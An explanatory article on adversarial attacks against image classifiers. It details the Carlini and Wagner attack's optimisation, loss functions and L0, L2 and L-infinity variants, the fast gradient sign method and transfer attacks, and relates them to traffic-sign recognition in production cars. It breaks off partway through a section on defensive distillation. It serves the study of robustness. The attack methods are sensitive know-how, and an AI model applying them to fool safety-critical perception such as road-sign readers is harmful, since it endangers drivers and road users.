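# The Carlini and Wagner attack, the adversarial patch and road-sign recognition

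## How a classifier labels an image and how a car reads a road sign

The Carlini and Wagner attack and the adversarial patch both make an image-recognition program give a wrong answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented a method that computes a very small change to an image, often too small to notice, that makes a neural network give the image a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The adversarial patch, which followed in 2017, is a printable pattern that can be as conspicuous as a sticker and that controls the network's answer from anywhere in the camera's view. Both work reliably on the models that researchers use. Many cars now read road signs with neural networks too. The evidence on how far the two attacks endanger those cars differs between digital experiments, printed signs, production cars and accident records, partly because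 a car does much more with an image than a laboratory model does.

### From pixels to a label

A neural network receives a digital image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner scale each number from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so a small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. The network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces a raw score for each possible label, called a logit and written Z, and the network outputs the label with the highest logit. A network that gives one label to a whole image is called a classifier.

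The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + exp(Z₂) + … + exp(Zₘ))

A hypothetical classifier with three labels might give a photograph of a stop sign logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit". The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

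Training usually measures how wrong an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label (here −ln 0.844, or 0.17). The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose a little. The backpropagation algorithm computes these slopes by working backwards from the loss through the layers. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many labelled images.

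Backpropagation computes slopes for each layer's inputs as well as its weights, because it needs the input slopes to work back to the previous layer. The first layer's inputs are the pixels, so the calculation that improves the weights also gives the direction to change each pixel to make the answer worse. An attacker uses these directions to change the image and leaves the weights as they are.

### Changing the image instead of the weights

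Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative, so every number in the image moves up or down by the same small amount ε.

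Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in the stop sign image affects the "stop" logit with a slope of either 0.025 or −0.025, affects the "yield" logit with the opposite slope, and doesn't affect the "speed limit" logit. Let ε be 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing one number by ε then shifts the "stop" and "yield" logits by only 0.0005 each. The method chooses the direction of each change so that the shifts add up, which moves each of these logits by 3,072 × 0.0005, or about 1.54.

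| Label | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.00 | 0.844 | 2.46 | 0.239 |
| Yield | 2.00 | 0.114 | 3.54 | 0.705 |
| Speed limit | 1.00 | 0.042 | 1.00 | 0.056 |

A person still sees a stop sign in the picture, but the classifier now labels it "yield". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and the net shift would typically be about 0.03.

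An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first ones for deep networks. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet left about half of the answers correct. The search was slow, but the fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient. With it, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple classifier misread 99.9% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard collection, and a deeper network misread 89.4%. They set ε at 0.25, a quarter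 of the full brightness range, though people can still read digits altered that much.

Researchers are less sure why the attack works. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly around an ordinary image, so many tiny changes add up as they do in the table. Carlini and Wagner thought this appeared to be true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported measurements that count against this explanation. The original and altered images lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The invented stop sign is therefore a fair illustration of how small changes can add up, but real networks are not as simple.

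The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct label and succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, for instance "speed limit" for a stop sign. The attacker computes the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that this loss falls.

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in three ways. The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. The L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. In the altered stop sign, all 1,024 pixels changed, so the L0 distance is 1,024. The L2 distance is about 1.1 and the L∞ distance is 0.02. A black sticker on a white part of the sign changes few pixels but has an L∞ distance near 1. Carlini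 and Wagner built one attack for each distance to test a protective training method called defensive distillation. They regarded none of the three distances as a perfect measure of what people notice.

All of this requires the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. Carlini and Wagner assume full knowledge of the target model, which makes theirs a white-box attack. Someone who wants to attack a car seldom has that access. Manufacturers keep their sign-reading software closed, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, know of no effective general way to reverse-engineer it. That leaves a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the adversarial example on a model they do have, the surrogate, and uses it on the one they cannot inspect. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that some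 examples transfer between two small digit classifiers of the same type, but most do not. Their examples caused errors in 100% of cases on the network they were computed for. Examples made for the larger network caused errors in 20.3% of cases on the smaller one, and examples made for the smaller network caused errors in 6.6% of cases on the larger one. Random noise of greater size caused no errors on either.

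### From a camera frame to a warning or a stop

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is a car function that uses a camera to find and read road signs. A camera frame shows a whole street, and the sign may be a small patch of red near the edge, so one label for the whole picture would be useless. The car needs a detector, a network that finds several objects in an image and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions that probably hold an object and then label each region. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and labels in a single pass, which is faster.

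Detectors are open to attacks that don't apply to classifiers. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there. To hide a sign, the attacker has to lower the confidence of every candidate box that covers it, because the detector still reports the sign if it keeps even one of them.

A car's software has to combine readings of a sign from many frames, so a single frame has little effect on the result. At 25 miles per hour, a car takes about four and a half seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames a second would photograph the sign some 130 times. One common technique, object tracking, retains a detection when later frames miss it, typically for no more than three seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. They also found that some production cars remember a sign until they have driven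 past its position, which is called spatial memorisation.

Many cars then compare the result with a map. Nissan's manual for the 2025 Juke Hybrid describes a speed limit display that combines live camera recognition with map data. A map may provide the limit when a sign is hidden, or conflict with a false sign, but it can also be wrong. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, a page of the Model 3 manual, lists incorrect or outdated map entries among the causes of inaccurate limits, along with fog, glare and signs in non-standard formats. Under the European Union's rules for speed assistance, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), a numerical speed limit sign on the road should take precedence over any other information in the vehicle.

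Cars differ in what they do after reading a sign. The mildest response is to show an icon, which in Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* stays on the display for a set time and distance. The Nissan also chimes once when the limit changes and four times when the driver exceeds it. In a Tesla with cruise control on, the driver can touch the displayed limit to make it the new cruising speed, so a misread sign can change the car's speed, but only if the driver accepts it. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a function, still in beta, that controls the car more directly. When cruise control or Autosteer (automatic steering) is active, the function stops the car at a detected stop sign, and the driver must press the accelerator to go on. Tesla warns that even its latest maps lack some stop signs and that the function relies heavily on the cameras. If a stop sign is missing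 from the map and hidden from the cameras, only the driver is left to stop the car.

That driver is the main difference between driver assistance and driverless operation. Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates* describes the industry's levels of automation: at Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed but the driver is legally responsible throughout, at Level 3 the manufacturer assumes liability under certain conditions, and at Level 4 the car drives itself. Most of the cars at issue are at Level 2 or below. S&P Global (2025) puts Level 2 systems at 40% of vehicles sold worldwide in 2024 and expects 62% by 2032. A person who sees a stop sign with odd stickers on it will normally brake whatever the dashboard shows. In a driverless car, any correction has to come from the map, the other sensors or the planning software.

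The number of cars with TSR is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found evidence of TSR for at least 13. They estimated that at most 13.3 million of the 15.6 million vehicles sold that year had it, counting every car of a brand that offers it. The true figure could be far lower. Mazda is one of the 13, but in the Highway Loss Data Institute's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), an analysis of American insurance data, cars with TSR account for only 3% of the time for which Mazdas of those model years had collision insurance. This is partly because Mazda introduced TSR in its 2021 models, but a fatigue alert introduced the same model year reached 7%. In *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS)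 found no clear effect of Mazda's TSR on insurance claims and said this might be because few cars had it.

### Kinds of evidence about the danger

Digital experiments, in which the attacker sets every pixel exactly, can show how small a change will fool a known network. Tests of printed patches and signs on research models can show whether an attack still works despite the effects of the printer, camera, distance, angle and light. Only tests on production cars can show whether a pattern computed on a surrogate model fools a complete commercial system. Calculation and simulation can estimate how often misread frames would lead to a driving error such as a missed stop, as long as the assumed car resembles a real one. Research on defences can prove that no attack within stated limits will succeed or, more often, report which attacks a defence has withstood so far. Incident records can show whether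 such attacks have hurt anyone on the road, if somebody recognised and reported them.

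## How the Carlini and Wagner attack is built

Carlini and Wagner begin with the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed three years earlier. An attacker takes an image x, chooses a wrong label t, and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier output t:

minimise D(x, x + δ)

such that C(x + δ) = t

and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

D is one of the three distances (L0, L2 or L∞), and C(x + δ) is the label the classifier gives the altered image. The last line keeps each of the n numbers in the altered image between 0 and 1, because numbers outside that range don't correspond to any real brightness.

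A researcher measuring a network's robustness cares whether a change is the smallest possible, though an attacker in the street has little reason to. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.3, the nearest one lies at 0.3 or closer. Each result is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a bound that is far too high. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) adds that researchers limit the size of the change because this makes the task harder, and that in many security-critical situations a very large change would serve an attacker just as well.

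### Replacing the label with a score

Gradient descent and similar methods rely on slopes, and a label has no useful slope. Suppose a program slightly darkens one pixel of a stop sign, then keeps making small changes. The label stays "stop" until at some point it jumps to another value. Before the jump, the label alone doesn't show whether the program is getting closer. Carlini and Wagner say that existing algorithms have difficulty with the label constraint because it is highly non-linear.

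They replace it with a function f that is zero or negative when the classifier outputs t and positive otherwise. They then move f out of the constraints and into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

such that x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The positive constant c sets how much weight f gets relative to the distance. For some value of c, the best solution to this problem is also the best solution to the original one. Szegedy and colleagues had used the same method with cross-entropy as f, but they multiplied the distance by the constant instead. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describes the choice of f as the only difference between the two formulations.

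An invented classifier with two pixels and two labels shows what c does. Its logits are

Z_stop = 3x₁ + x₂ and Z_yield = x₁ + 3x₂

The image is x = (0.7, 0.3), which gives "stop" a logit of 2.4 and "yield" a logit of 1.6. "Stop" leads by a margin of 0.8. Let f be this margin for as long as it is positive, and zero after that, and let D be the squared L2 distance. While "stop" is ahead, the quantity to minimise is

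δ₁² + δ₂² + c · (0.8 + 2δ₁ − 2δ₂)

Its slopes are 2δ₁ + 2c and 2δ₂ − 2c, and both are zero at δ = (−c, +c). The best move is therefore to darken the first pixel by c and brighten the second by c, which reduces the margin to 0.8 − 4c. With c = 0.1, the image becomes (0.6, 0.4) and "stop" still leads by 0.4, so the attack fails, as it does for every c below 0.2. At c = 0.2, the image reaches the boundary between the two labels at (0.5, 0.5), where both logits equal 2 and the L2 distance from the original is 0.28. The slightest step further makes the classifier output "yield". A larger c changes nothing here, since f is zero beyond the boundary and further movement can't reduce it.

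### Seven candidates for f

Any f that is zero or negative only on success would work. Carlini and Wagner tried seven and found large differences between them. In the table, Fᵢ is the probability that the softmax gives label i, and Zᵢ is the label's logit. A raised plus sign means "this value if it is positive, otherwise zero", and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth version of this function. Each figure is the average L2 distance for the successful attacks on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, with the success rate in brackets.

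| Function | Form | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy loss for t, shifted by a constant | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂ | (max Fᵢ − Fₜ)⁺ | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃ | softplus(max Fᵢ − Fₜ) − log 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄ | (0.5 − Fₜ)⁺ | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅ | negative logarithm of Fₜ, rescaled | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
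| f₆ | (max Zᵢ − Zₜ)⁺ | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇ | softplus(max Zᵢ − Zₜ) − log 2 | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

Each maximum runs over all labels except t. The table describes f₁ and f₅ in words because Carlini has since admitted that two of the paper's equations are wrong and can be fixed by changing constants. He does not say which, but f₅ must be one of them, since the printed version takes the logarithm of a negative number.

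The most successful function is f₆, the margin between logits used in the two-pixel example. With f₂, the same margin computed from probabilities, the attack succeeds in only 44% of cases. The average distance for f₂ is 3.22, smaller than the 3.47 for f₆, but it covers only the successful cases, which were presumably the easy ones. Cross-entropy always succeeds, at distances about a quarter larger than those of f₆. Carlini and Wagner describe it as the worst of the seven, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where the attack often fails with three other functions.

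Carlini and Wagner explain the differences in terms of c. They recorded the target label's logit as they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial example. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of two datasets. The softmax probability computed from this logit follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. For f₁, they measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) around the original image and 2⁻¹ (one half) at the nearest adversarial example.

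No single c suits both ends of that search. At the start, a small step of length ε adds ε to the distance and lowers the other term by c times the gradient times ε. The step lowers the total only if c is larger than one divided by the gradient, or about a million. Near the boundary, a c of about 2 would be enough. With c at a million, f far outweighs the distance there, and gradient descent follows the steepest decrease in f, however far that moves the image. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for f₄ was indeed 10⁶. A logit has roughly the same slope throughout the search, so a single c can balance the two terms all the way. The slope need not be exactly constant, and the later measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* suggest that it is not.

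The argument holds for f₄, which depends directly on the target's probability, but not for cross-entropy as textbooks define it. Cross-entropy for the target is −log Fₜ, and its slope with respect to the target's logit is Fₜ − 1. This slope is steepest, close to −1, when the target's probability is close to zero, and it flattens as the probability approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a study of targeted transfer attacks, derives the same flattening and treats it as a problem for the end of the search. By contrast, the gradient can be tiny at the start of an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct label. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes how this gradient shrinks when a network is almost certain of the correct label, until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. On one network for small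 colour photographs, nearly every component was rounded to zero, and dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient.

The extra distance with cross-entropy more likely arises after the label has changed. The margin function is then zero, so, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* points out, the algorithm only has the distance left to reduce. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability rises from one half towards 1, so minimizing it keeps pulling the image away from the original. In the two-pixel example with c = 1, the margin function leaves the image at (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.28, while cross-entropy takes it to about (0.35, 0.65), at a distance of 0.50. One version of the paper by Carlini and Wagner gives much the same reason, saying that gradient descent on this loss finds "very strong, but very distant" examples. This doesn't explain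 why f₅, which is also built on the logarithm of the target's probability, came within about 3% of f₆ for random labels, and the printed equations are too unreliable to settle the question.

The advantage of logits has held up in a separate test. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reran the attack on two small networks that classify colour photographs. The version with logits succeeded every time. Versions that used softmax probabilities or cross-entropy failed on images where the cross-entropy loss was zero, because the gradient there gave no meaningful direction.

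### The L2 attack in full

The finished L2 attack searches for the values w that solve

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

with

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest logit among all labels other than the target, and the formula subtracts the target's logit from it. With κ = 0, the formula is f₆.

The expression with tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, keeps brightness within its limits. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes. The optimiser can then change w freely, without a rule about valid pixels. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel starts at w = 0.42, a brightness of 0.7, and ends at w = 0, a brightness of 0.5. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner multiply by slightly more than one half to avoid a division by zero.

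Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh substitution with two simpler methods. Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips every number that has left the range. This can work badly with optimisers that carry information over from one step to the next, because the clipping changes the image without updating that information. Clipped gradient descent puts the clipping inside f instead. A number can then drift far above 1, where small changes to it have no effect on f, so the optimiser has no slope to bring it back. For f₆ and a random target, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projected gradient descent and 4.11 with clipped gradient descent. The substitution was clearly better than clipped gradient descent, but no better than projected gradient descent.

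Carlini and Wagner chose Adam as the optimiser. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number using the slopes at earlier steps. Standard gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples but took longer. In 92% of runs, Adam came within 95% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps, but they still ran it for 10,000.

The program repeats all of this for different values of c. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but at larger distances. The two-pixel example doesn't show this increase in distance, because the direction in which its margin falls fastest leads straight to the nearest point of the boundary. In a real network that direction can lead elsewhere, and with a large c the first steps follow it regardless of distance. The smallest c that works was usually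 the best choice. It gave a distance within 5% of the best one found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The program finds it by binary search. A value of c that fails is too small and one that succeeds may be too large, so the next value to try lies between them. Carlini and Wagner allowed 20 rounds in their comparison, with a complete run of Adam in each.

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. The attack therefore starts from several random points in a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In one version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner say this reduces the distance by an average of 12%.

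The last step turns the result into an ordinary image file, which stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. Rounding to these steps can undo the attack because its changes are so small. Earlier attacks made such large changes that rounding hardly mattered. The two-pixel solution of (0.5, 0.5) corresponds to 127.5 steps for each pixel, which the file can't store. Storing 127 and 128 puts "yield" just ahead, but storing 128 and 127 leaves "stop" ahead. The program rounds every number to the nearest step, and if this spoils the adversarial example, it changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed, and they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

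### What κ does

An adversarial example on the boundary is fragile because the target label has almost no lead over the runner-up. The parameter κ (kappa) sets a required lead, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes as the minimum confidence margin that the attacker wants. With κ = 0.4, f keeps falling after the label has changed, until the target's logit is 0.4 above every other. After that f is flat, and only the distance is left to reduce.

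| c | Image with κ = 0 | Lead of "yield" | Image with κ = 0.4 | Lead of "yield" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.4 | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 |

In the two-pixel example the attack now needs c = 0.3. It ends at (0.4, 0.6), where "stop" has a logit of 1.8 and "yield" one of 2.2, and the softmax gives "yield" a probability of 0.60. The change is larger, with an L2 distance of 0.42 instead of 0.28. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they wanted the smallest change and raised it when they wanted an example that would also fool a second network.

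A given κ has different effects on different networks. Multiplying all the logits of the two-pixel classifier by ten would leave every image's label unchanged, but a lead of 0.4 would then take only a tenth as much extra movement. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* raises a related objection to the margin function. Because the function depends on the scale of the logits, an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too.

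### The L0 attack

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. A pixel that has changed by 0.001 adds as much to the count as one that has changed by 0.9. Reducing the larger change slightly leaves the count the same, so the slope is zero until the change is removed completely, when the count drops by one.

Carlini and Wagner get around this problem by using the L2 attack to decide which pixels to leave unchanged. The program first runs the L2 attack on the whole image. For each pixel, it then multiplies the size of the change by the slope of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed to lowering f. It freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It repeats these steps until the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example, then returns the last one it found. Choosing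 which pixel to freeze by the size of its change alone would be simpler, but it led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

In the two-pixel example, the L2 attack changes both pixels by 0.2, and the two contribute equally. If the program freezes the second pixel, the first must close the margin alone, which takes a change of 0.4 and gives the image (0.3, 0.3). The L0 distance falls from two to one, and the L2 distance rises from 0.28 to 0.40. Freezing the first pixel as well would leave nothing to change, so the search ends there. The L0 attack generally makes fewer but larger changes, and Carlini and Wagner found them visible on MNIST digits.

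An earlier L0 attack by Papernot and colleagues, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, instead started with no changed pixels and added the most promising ones step by step. Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels works better because useless pixels can be identified from a complete adversarial example, whereas the earlier attack had to predict which pixels would become useful. Their method is still greedy because it never unfreezes a pixel, even if a later combination could have used it. The final set of changed pixels may therefore not be the smallest possible.

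To save time, the program starts each new run from the previous solution, which is called a warm start. This helps because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. The program also chooses c more simply than the L2 attack does. It starts with a very low value, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles it until the attack succeeds or c passes a limit, such as 10¹⁰.

### The L∞ attack

The L∞ distance has a slope only for the number that has changed most. Suppose that one number has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. Only the first change affects the distance, so gradient descent reduces it. It also increases the second change, because larger changes still lower f. The second change is now the largest, and the next step does the reverse. The search can swing back and forth almost indefinitely without reducing the distance. Carlini and Wagner tried minimising the L∞ distance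 directly in this way and got very poor results.

They replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (δᵢ − τ)⁺

Here δᵢ is the size of the change to number i, up or down. All changes above the threshold τ now count at once, so reducing one no longer leads the program to let another grow past τ. The threshold starts at 1, which permits any change. Whenever the program finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and solves the problem again from the previous solution. It stops when some change has to exceed τ. The program chooses c by the same doubling rule as in the L0 attack.

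The smallest L∞ change in the two-pixel example is 0.2 for each pixel. After fifteen reductions, τ is 0.206 and a solution still exists. The sixteenth reduction lowers τ to 0.185, where there is no solution, and the search ends. Since each reduction is 10%, the result can be at most about 11% above the true minimum, provided that the inner search never misses a solution. In a real network it may well miss one, because gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a solution that exists.

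### What the attack costs

All three attacks need the logits and their gradients, so the attacker must have full access to the network. Carlini and Wagner ask users of their published code, *nn robust attacks*, to supply a version of the network that stops before the softmax.

Each run also produces a change that is designed for only one image. A photograph of the same sign taken from a metre further away has different pixels, so the attack has to be run again. The adversarial patch addresses this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises one pattern for its average effect over many random positions, sizes, angles and backgrounds.

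The attack needs considerable computing time by the standards of 2016. Trying 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each takes 200,000 gradient computations per image, while the fast gradient sign method needs one. Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones. The exception was the iterative gradient sign method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step in smaller steps and was about ten times as fast as theirs. Their L0 attack took 2 to 10 times as long as an optimised version of the saliency map attack. They gave no exact times because only some of their programs ran hundreds of attacks in parallel on a graphics processor, which would have made the comparison unfair. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

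The attack's running time of a few minutes is a serious obstacle for a defender who wants to produce fresh adversarial examples throughout a network's training, though not for someone who wants one altered picture. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, suggests fixing c in advance to avoid the search, and the library lets users set the number of rounds and steps. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and Oliveira (2018) removed the search by handling the direction of the change separately from its size. Their attack reached comparable L2 distances in as few as 100 steps and could be used in training.

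Carlini now thinks the attack was too complicated. He says Adam, the long runs, the search over c and the tanh substitution each improved the results by about 5%, but together made the attack slow and hard to understand. He prefers plain projected gradient descent, which later researchers adopted under that name. His view is consistent with the paper's figures for f₆, where projection did as well as tanh. The choice of f mattered far more, because some of the other functions failed on most images.

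Later attacks have also improved on the original L0 and L∞ methods, though by how much is less certain. Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, reports smaller changes and shorter running times than existing attacks for both distances, and results comparable with the best for L2. Such results depend heavily on how each researcher sets up the comparison. *AttackBench* (2024) tested more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks under equal conditions, and very few outperformed all the others. Bugs kept many of the rest from finding better solutions or from running at all.

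## What the attack did to trained classifiers in digital experiments

Carlini and Wagner ran their three attacks on networks trained on three standard image collections. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, 32 pixels square. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The small networks they trained for MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 99.5% of the digits and 80% of the photographs. For ImageNet they used an existing network, Inception v3, whose five highest-scoring labels include the correct one for 96% of images. They attacked 1,000 images from each collection.

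Some wrong labels are harder to reach than others. For example, making the network classify a 7 as a 6 was one of the few cases where the L2 attack visibly changed a digit. Carlini and Wagner therefore chose a wrong label at random for each image, and separately tried all the wrong labels to find the easiest and the hardest. On ImageNet, they tried only 100 random labels to save time.

All three attacks produced the required label for every image in all of these tests. The table compares their average distances with those of earlier attacks. One earlier attack, DeepFool, treats the network as linear to estimate the nearest boundary, steps towards it, and repeats this until the label changes. It accepts any wrong label, so its results should be compared with those for the easiest label. Where an attack's success rate was below 100%, the table gives the rate in brackets and the average covers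 only the successes.

| Distance and wrong label | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2, easiest | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L2, random | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L∞, easiest | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L∞, easiest | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
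| L∞, easiest | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.004 |
| L∞, random | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞, random | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞, random | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L0, random | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0, random | Saliency map, better version | 45 | 58 | did not run |

If the change is spread evenly over the image, the L2 distance of 1.76 for MNIST comes to about 16 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel. The 0.33 for CIFAR-10 comes to one and a half steps per color value, and the 0.96 for ImageNet to half a step. The attacker can spread the change over more values in a larger image. In the L0 results, the attack likewise changed a smaller share of the larger images, 410 pixels (0.5%) on ImageNet and 16 (2%) on MNIST.

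The 1.76 is also about half of the 3.47 that Carlini and Wagner reported for the same collection when they compared functions for f. They do not explain the difference, so figures from the two comparisons should not be mixed.

The fast gradient sign method nearly always succeeded when any wrong label would do, but mostly failed when it had to produce a particular one. The saliency map attack could not be run on ImageNet because it searches through pairs of pixel values, which would take about 2³⁶ operations per step on images of that size. Carlini and Wagner recorded this as a failure on every image, but it does not measure how well the network resists the attack.

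They also started from a black picture and computed the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. When Papernot and colleagues had tried this with the saliency map attack, a person could recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5, but none of the digits was recognisable with the new attacks.

### Two claims about the L∞ attack

The paper's abstract describes the attacks as "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones, but the table has one exception. For the easiest label on CIFAR-10, the Carlini and Wagner attack averaged a distortion of 0.0092, 18% more than iterative gradient sign's 0.0078. The gap is about a third of a brightness step, too small to see. Part of it may come from the threshold τ, which the attack lowers by 10% at a time, but this can account for an excess of at most about 11%. The search must also have missed some solutions, or rounding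 must have increased the distortion.

Carlini and Wagner's other claim is that they can give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit in each pixel. An image file stores each brightness value as eight bits, and the lowest is worth one step, or about 0.004. Their average L∞ distances are 0.004 for the easiest label, 0.006 for a random one and 0.01 for the hardest, or roughly one, one and a half, and two and a half steps. One step was therefore typically enough for the easiest label, but many images needed more for a random label and most must have needed more for the hardest. Flipping the lowest bit is also more restrictive than moving by one step, since it can only raise even values and lower odd ones. Raising 127 to 128, for example, changes all eight bits. In the paper's introduction, they make a weaker claim that fits the figures better, which is that in "one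 extreme example" such changes made the network misclassify images.

### Defensive distillation

The main purpose of the attacks was to test defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed. Distillation was originally a way to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. The second network learns from the first one's probabilities instead of from plain labels. For a badly written 7, the first network might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1", which tells the second network that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and added a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

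pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ / T) / (exp(Z₁ / T) + exp(Z₂ / T) + … + exp(Zₘ / T))

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The training has four steps:

1. Train the first network with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run it on all the training images, still at T, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, again at T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

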